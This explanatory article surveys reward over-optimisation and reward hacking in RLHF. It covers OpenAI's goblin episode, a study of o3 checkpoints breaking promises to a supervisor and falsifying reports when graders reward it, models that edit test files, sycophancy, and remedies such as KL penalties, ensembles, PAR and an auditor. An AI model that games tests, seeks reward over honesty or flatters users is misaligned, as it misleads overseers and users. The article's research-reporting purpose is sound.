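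Even a small reward advantage can make a rare habit common. Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention a goblin before RL training, and these answers score 0.2 points higher than otherwise similar ones. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, goblins would appear in 6.9% of the optimal policy's answers, and with $\beta = 0.05$, in 35.5%.

A word can become more common without being rewarded itself if it tends to appear in answers that are rewarded for something else. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this with an artificial task in which the reward depends only on an action's quality, and each action also has or lacks a separate trait. Over repeated GRPO updates, the trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. It could not spread if none of the available actions had it. Creature words might likewise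 have spread because they tended to appear in answers that were playful in other ways, although OpenAI's audit cannot separate this from a direct preference for the words.

A judge who reads one answer at a time is also unlikely to notice this fault. OpenAI says a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. The habit became annoying because it appeared in so many answers, and a reward that scores each answer separately doesn't account for how often the policy has already used the same joke. The over-optimised Reddit summaries had a similar problem with stock phrases, as did the image generators that collapsed into producing near-identical pictures.

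The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The same weights produce answers with and without the instructions, so an update made in one setting can change behaviour in the other. The problem grew worse when some of the model's answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5. The model had also begun to overuse the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

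OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress such mentions. Removing a faulty reward may therefore not remove what the policy learned from it, especially once later training has copied the behaviour.

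### Do policies learn to pursue approval itself?

A policy can develop a habit of writing about goblins without any representation of what scored them highly, because training only has to make the words more likely. A policy might instead learn to work out what its grader rewards, then do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

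Watching ordinary behaviour is usually not enough to detect it. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and one that follows the developers' intentions will act identically. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and the users or developers prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.

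One test measured whether the model put single or double quotation marks around text in computer code. Let $R_1$ be how often the first copy uses double quotes, after learning that the grader prefers them and users prefer single ones. Let $R_2$ be how often the second copy uses double quotes, after learning the reverse. The gap is $R_1 - R_2$, and a positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over users'.

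The documents have to include both preferences, because when the researchers described only one authority's taste, models inferred that others shared it. A model that switched to double quotes might then have been trying to please the user. To test the method, the researchers trained three models, one each to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, and checked whether it could identify whom each model was trained to please. It mostly did, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

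They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

In a harder test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete the coding task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

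| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to this 87% rate before it had learned from any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion made it little more dishonest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty had a much larger effect. The model remained dishonest when only the leadership wanted honesty, which still suggests that its honesty depended heavily on what it believed would earn a reward. In a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the gap was also small early in training and large later.

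These results concern code graders, not rewards learned from people. The same applies to the two reward-hacking models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied for another experiment. Redwood had trained them on coding tasks scored by unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. On short programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned, so learning to cheat on tests apparently made them more responsive to graders in general.

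Højmark and colleagues stress that their evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run of one model family. Most of the tasks were short, and a model that fails to recall the documents during a task will seem indifferent to the grader even if it isn't. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable problems, but did not find the effect. The two models and training runs differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking.

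### When would reward-seeking spread?

What policies exploit may depend on how varied their training is. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy mathematical model in which more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough.

Suppose training consists of 200 updates spread evenly over 20 kinds of task. Each kind has its own trick that raises the score, and every update on that kind multiplies the trick's odds by 1.05. After 10 updates on each kind, the odds of each trick have grown 1.6-fold. Working out what the grader rewards helps on every kind of task, so all 200 updates reinforce it, and its odds grow about 17,000-fold. If all 200 updates had been on one kind of task, the odds of that task's trick would have grown just as much.

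In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues develop a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They have checked its account of how traits change in several reinforcement learning pipelines, and they want to use such measurements to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Højmark and colleagues did not vary the mix of tasks, so their o3 result cannot show whether task variety matters.

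Trying to do what the user wants is also useful across many tasks, so the same updates would reinforce it. Varied training favours reward-seeking over narrow tricks, but it favours reward-seeking over good intentions only where the reward is wrong. A learned reward is wrong on answers that the reward model overrates and on answers that mislead its labellers. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF may be most aware of what earns a reward in conversations, but their tests used mostly programming tasks.

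## What limits the drift, and at what cost?

The simplest way to limit the damage from a faulty reward is to optimise it less, either with a KL penalty or by stopping early. In OpenAI's gold-model experiments, the two had about the same effect on quality. Both keep the policy near the kinds of answers the reward model scores most reliably, but neither corrects the scores.

### What a KL penalty costs

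The penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, so it is the same for a useful change as for a harmful one of the same size. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on Llama-3.1-8B. Its sycophancy test checks whether a model keeps to a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness score |
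|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 |

The penalty removed about 41% of the rise in sycophancy, along with 26% of the gain in helpfulness.

If the policy is already over-optimised, a stronger penalty can improve it. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), raising the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward, but a judge preferred the policy's answers more often. However, a penalty strong enough to prevent any decline may also prevent much of the improvement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), eliminating over-optimisation of a single reward model required a weight of 0.2, and the final policy was clearly worse than policies trained with weaker penalties combined with other remedies.

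### Choosing a budget when the true reward is unseen

A developer who could measure the true reward during training would stop when it peaked. A second reward model that isn't used to train the policy can serve as a substitute for the true reward. In 2022, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They optimised the policy against one model and scored its answers with the other. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point.

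Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, suspect that this gap understates the problem, because both reward models shared the same pretraining. To test the effect of pretraining, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one of them picked the best of several answers, models from the same pretraining run rated its choices much higher than models from other runs did.

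A model used to measure drift should therefore be pretrained differently from the reward model used in training, and preferably trained on different preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues also used a larger T5 evaluator trained on the same comparisons, and it missed some of the decline that a separate language model, PaLM 2, detected.

Model judges may still share a bias towards flattery or confident mistakes, so people should compare some of the answers too. This takes far fewer judgements than training a reward model. With 800 comparisons per checkpoint and win rates near 50%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points for each win rate and 2.5 points for the difference between two checkpoints. A five-point fall would be about twice the standard error of the difference. Since gold-reward curves are fairly flat around their peaks, a few widely spaced checkpoints may be enough to find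 a reasonable budget.

Eisenstein and colleagues point out that stopping a run early may miss a policy with the same KL divergence but a higher reward, which longer training could find. They therefore trained a separate policy for each penalty weight until it had roughly converged. This gives a cleaner comparison of KL budgets but requires several complete runs.

### Distrusting uncertain scores

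Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust a score less when they disagree. Coste and colleagues tried three ways of combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ of an answer:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

The minimum and the variance-penalised score are pessimistic, because they mark an answer down when the models disagree. The mean is not, and one badly mistaken model can raise it a long way. In this invented example with three reward models, $\lambda$ is 0.5:

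| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 1.0, 1.2, 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.0 |
| Contains a phrase that one model overrates | 0.4, 0.5, 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.4 |
| Padded list that all three overrate | 1.8, 1.9, 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.80 | 0.5 |

Of the first two answers, the mean ranks the worse one higher, while both pessimistic scores rank the better one higher. All three methods rank the padded list highest, because the models give it similarly high scores. Pessimistic scoring can also reject good answers. An unusual but excellent answer with scores of 2.0, 2.2 and 0.6 would lose to the plain one under the minimum, because one model scored it too low.

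Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences, and in one version of the experiment they reversed 25% of them to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, neither pessimistic method of combining the models' scores showed over-optimisation, but averaging the scores did when the labels were noisy. With 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single model by about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it.

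Under PPO, the pessimistic methods only reduced over-optimisation. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it, with no notable loss of performance. Eliminating it with a single reward model took a weight 20 times as large, so the smaller penalty let the policy move further before the penalty outweighed the reward.

Using five reward models means that all five must score every answer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this computation by giving one reward model several output layers on a shared network. A version with three output layers reached a gold score similar to that of three separate models. But output layers that share a network probably make many of the same mistakes.

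### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles. Their ensembles worked better when the members came from different pretraining runs. When 3-billion-parameter reward models selected the best of n Reddit summaries, the larger T5 evaluator rated the selected summaries above the supervised model's 90% of the time with separately pretrained members, 87.3% with members that shared a pretraining run, and 85.3% with a single reward model. Pretraining several models takes far more compute than fine-tuning several copies of one.

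Even the more varied ensembles failed when all their members overrated the same feature. In the helpfulness comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were in list format, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. A policy trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, apparently because summaries that claim less are less likely to contain errors.

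The reward models in an ensemble can give usefully different scores on borderline cases and still extrapolate in the same direction on unfamiliar text. Their scores match there because the models were trained similarly, so a developer who takes the match as a sign that the scores are reliable will be misled.

The minimum also did worse overall than the other ways of combining scores in these experiments, though the differences were small. Each reward model's zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. If one model scores every answer to a prompt five points lower than the others, it will usually supply the minimum, and the ensemble's score is then just that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the reward model's loss that pulls the scores of the two answers in each pair towards a sum of zero.

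### Limiting how much a high score counts

Fu and colleagues change the reward instead of the reward model. They subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, written by the reference policy, and apply a sigmoid:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

In Preference as Reward (PAR), the reward is the probability, predicted under the Bradley-Terry model, that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. Raising an answer's score from level with the reference to one point ahead adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from four points ahead to five adds only 0.011.

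The sigmoid doesn't change the order of two answers to the same prompt, so it cannot correct a reward model that ranks them wrongly. It limits the gain from a very high score, including the rare extreme scores that make heavy-tailed errors dangerous. Under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, it also means the best policy can change the ratio of two answers' probabilities by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ that factor is about 22,000. Fu and colleagues used $\beta = 0.005$ in their main comparison, which raises the factor to $e^{200}$, so this limit cannot explain their results.

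The paper attributes the sigmoid's benefit to its effect on PPO's critic. Large rewards vary more and are harder for the critic to predict, and poor predictions make the policy's updates erratic. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic, and this is consistent with the explanation. But GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group, which may make the sigmoid's rescaling less useful.

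The main comparison trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the data. A language model then compared its answers with the supervised model's on a set of general instructions, with an adjustment for length:

| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped near its running average | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| From five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% | 1,073 |
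| Rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping also bounds the reward, so a bound alone is not enough. The clipped range moved with the running average, so its ceiling may have risen as the policy's scores rose.

These win rates exaggerate what a careful developer would gain, because the policy trained on the unchanged reward had already collapsed by the time they were measured. PAR had only a limited effect on the quality of the best checkpoint. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse under either reward, and the benefit was less clear. PAR's main advantage is that a developer can stop training somewhat late without losing most of the gains.

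Fu and colleagues also suggest stopping training when the shaped reward levels off, since the win rate was still high at that point in their experiments. This takes no extra work to monitor. However, a sigmoid levels off whenever answers score several points above the reference, whether or not people would agree with those scores. The plateau shows that further training against the reward model will add little to the shaped reward, but the quality of the answers still needs an independent check.

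### Asking people about the new answers

Fresh human comparisons, unlike these methods, give the reward model new information about the answers it scores wrongly. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues collected human judgements throughout training, on clips of the policy's current behaviour. When they instead trained the reward model beforehand and kept it fixed, the policy sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the video game Pong, for instance, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys.

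They also used an ensemble to decide which clips to show people, choosing the pairs on which its members disagreed most. In some tasks, this made performance worse. This method also cannot detect errors that all the members share.

Fresh samples help because optimisation makes overrated answers common enough to compare. In the earlier three-answer example, the reference policy wrote the overrated answer C 2% of the time, so only 4% of random pairs compared C with a different answer. Once training has raised C to 23%, 35% of pairs do. If the developer waits until C reaches 86%, the share of such pairs falls to 24%, because most pairs then contain C twice. Refreshing the reward model before the policy collapses is therefore both more informative and safer than waiting.

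*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts how much repeated relabelling should help. Suppose the policy travels a total distance $d$, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, in $k$ equal rounds with a new reward model for each. If every round follows the usual reinforcement learning curve from its beginning, the total gold reward is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k.$$

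The last term is the gain from using $k$ rounds instead of one. With the invented coefficients from earlier, $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, a policy at 100 nats has a gold reward of 1.39 after one round and 4.17 after four.

The prediction assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. It can't hold for many rounds, because the gain would grow without limit and the underlying curve fails at short distances. The paper associates $a$ with ordinary noise in the scores. Relabelling leaves $a$ unchanged, so it does nothing about that noise.

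### What to keep from earlier rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a large gold model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it. They varied which comparisons they kept, how they combined the reward models, and where each round's policy started.

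Pooling all the comparisons and restarting the policy from the supervised model worked best. In the first round, the gold score became negative beyond a divergence of about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and a small gap between the proxy and gold scores remained.

Some of this improvement came from having more data, since the pooled set had four times as many comparisons by the last round. But a version that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first round. It had no more data than the original reward model, so using fresher answers must have helped too.

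Continuing from the previous policy saves computation but also keeps its faults. When that policy was over-optimised again in the second round, it never recovered, and its mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Its outputs had become less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to reinforce. Averaging its weights with those from the start of the round helped overall but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting loses what the last policy had learned, except for what its answers contributed to the comparisons.

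These results also do not test the $\log k$ prediction. The best method restarted from the supervised model each round, so the distances did not accumulate across rounds as the formula requires.

### When the policy shapes its own reward

Repeated retraining creates a loop, because the policy's answers determine what the next reward model learns. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that standard training ignores half of this loop. Let $\phi$ be the reward model's weights and $\phi^*(\theta)$ the weights it would have after retraining on the answers of a policy with weights $\theta$. If $J$ is the policy's objective, its full gradient is

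$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

PPO and similar methods use only the first term, so they treat the reward model as fixed. The second term measures how the policy's answers would change the next reward model and, through it, the policy's own score. Gauthier and colleagues call this parameter steering. Without the second term, a policy may exploit the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting answers may reinforce those errors, which they call "alignment collapse".

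It is not obvious why retraining on correctly labelled answers would reinforce an error. In small experiments, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. Such a model cannot be right everywhere, so correcting it on some answers may create errors on others that the policy can exploit. Training only on recent data could have a similar effect if the reward model becomes less accurate on earlier answers.

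Their remedy approximates the missing term. For a reward model with a squared-error loss, the correction to an answer's reward is proportional to

$$-\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi\, r(x,y)\big\|^2,$$

where $U$ is the true reward. It lowers the reward of overrated answers and raises that of underrated ones, most of all where a training example would change the score a lot. Since nobody observes $U$, a second version estimates the error from how the reward model's predictions changed in its latest update.

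The researchers compared both versions with standard iterated training on a language model with 1 billion parameters, using 817 questions that test truthfulness. Excluding ties, a judge preferred the first version to standard training 63.2% of the time and the second 54.6% of the time. Much of the first version's advantage may come from its access to the simulated labeller's preferences when choosing answers to train on. The second version is the more realistic test, and its advantage was modest, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. The reward model's main network was also frozen, which limited how well it could adapt.

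Accounting for the loop can still be unsafe. Gauthier and colleagues note that the exact steering term gives a bonus to answers that push the reward model towards overestimating them, so a policy that maximised its future score could raise that score by introducing errors into the next reward model. Their approximation avoids this by tying the correction to the current error, but depends on the labels being right.

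### Adapting or auditing the reward during training

Collecting new comparisons is slow, so some researchers update the reward model without them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a reward model that takes the policy's hidden states as input along with the text. After each policy update, the researchers retrain only the final scoring layer and a small component that processes those states, which adds little computation. Combined with RLOO, the method raised the win rate on general instructions by 5.2% to 8.0%, and on Reddit summaries by 6.3%.

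The labels for these updates come from the reward model's own scores. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer counts as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. This can help the reward model keep up with changes in the policy, but it adds no information about what people prefer. If the reward model overrates the top answer, the update widens that answer's lead. The training loss is also designed to spread the scores within each group, and larger differences can speed up learning even when the ranking is no more accurate.

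Beigi and colleagues train a separate classifier, called the Auditor, to detect exploitation of a reward model. In the first stage, the reward model is fixed, and a policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores from it while avoiding detection by the Auditor, which is trained alongside it. The Auditor uses the reward model's hidden state to estimate the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good. Its training examples of good answers are preferred answers from the comparison data, which the researchers also check against a measure of correctness for the task. Its training examples of exploitation are Hacker answers that outscore the preferred answer and whose hidden states differ from the rejected answer's in an unusual direction.

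In the second stage, ordinary RLHF uses the reward

$$r_{\text{gated}} = r \cdot A^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how severe the reduction is. With $\gamma = 1$, a suspicious answer that scores 4 and has $A = 0.2$ earns 0.8, less than the 1.8 of an answer that scores 2 and has $A = 0.9$. The formula as written needs positive scores. If the suspicious answer had scored $-4$, the same multiplication would raise its reward to $-0.8$.

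The researchers compared this with several other remedies on Llama-3.1-8B. In the table, gaming means storing the expected outputs of visible tests or altering the tests. The last column uses tests that the model could not see.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Summary length | Gaming | Programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 tokens | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
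| Ensemble average | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the sycophancy that PPO added and kept nearly all the gain in helpfulness. Much of the benefit seems to come from searching for exploits in advance, because retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers also did better than the ensemble on every measure shown. A Hacker trained only on coding also became 22.5% more sycophantic, although its training didn't reward sycophancy. Similarly, an Auditor trained in one domain helped in others.

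The Auditor stays fixed during the second stage, so a policy might still find a trick that the Hacker missed. The researchers also had an advantage that many projects lack, because they were looking for known faults, sycophancy and test gaming, and could check the Auditor's good examples against task-specific measures.

### Replacing the reward model with a check

When a task has a verifiable answer, a developer can replace the learned reward with a program that checks the answer. A program that compares the final number in a maths solution with the correct one gives no credit for length, confidence or flattery, and its accuracy does not fall as the policy moves away from its starting point. This avoids the reward model's errors on whatever the program checks.

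Fu and colleagues cite research from 2026 showing that checking only final answers can reward invalid reasoning. On a yes-or-no question, a random guess earns the full reward half the time. When the guess is right, the update reinforces the whole argument that led to it. Scoring the intermediate steps addresses this, but usually brings back a learned or written standard that a policy can exploit.

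Tests of code are incomplete in a similar way. A program that stores the outputs for three visible tests passes all three without solving the problem. Hidden tests and fresh inputs make this harder, and blocking the policy from editing the test files prevents it from passing by changing the tests. The drawback is that designers have to build a checker that covers what they care about, which takes work.

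Many requests, such as how to word a difficult letter, have no answer that a program can check. Even when a program can check the answer, correctness is only part of quality. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers to reading questions, the model's explanations did not improve. Developers who add a preference reward for qualities other than correctness again risk over-optimising that reward.

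### When the labellers are wrong

Most of these remedies treat the labellers' judgement as the standard. Suppose the designers would value a flattering answer at 0.4, but labellers rate it as if it were worth 1.0. Three reward models that accurately predict the labellers' ratings might score it 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05. Taking the minimum still gives 0.95, and collecting more comparisons would not lower it. An auditor trained on the same choices would be unlikely to flag the answer.

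If labellers prefer flattery and the reward model learns that preference, a KL penalty or early stopping still limits how far the policy exploits the error, because neither depends on where the error came from. But the developer cannot find the right stopping point by asking the same labellers, because they will approve of the flattery at every checkpoint.

Correcting people's judgements means changing what they can see or how they evaluate it. Christiano's team, for example, added lines to the robot scene so that people could judge depth. For text, a developer can give labellers more time, sources to consult or the results of running the code, and can ask users again after they have acted on the advice. The developer can also mix in answers with known faults to measure how often labellers approve them, which greater agreement between labellers would not show.

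For tasks that people cannot judge unaided, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points to recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants trained on human feedback help people evaluate the work. The paper adds that this approach has theoretical limitations. An assistant that learned to be convincing instead of correct could also make the labellers' mistakes harder to notice.
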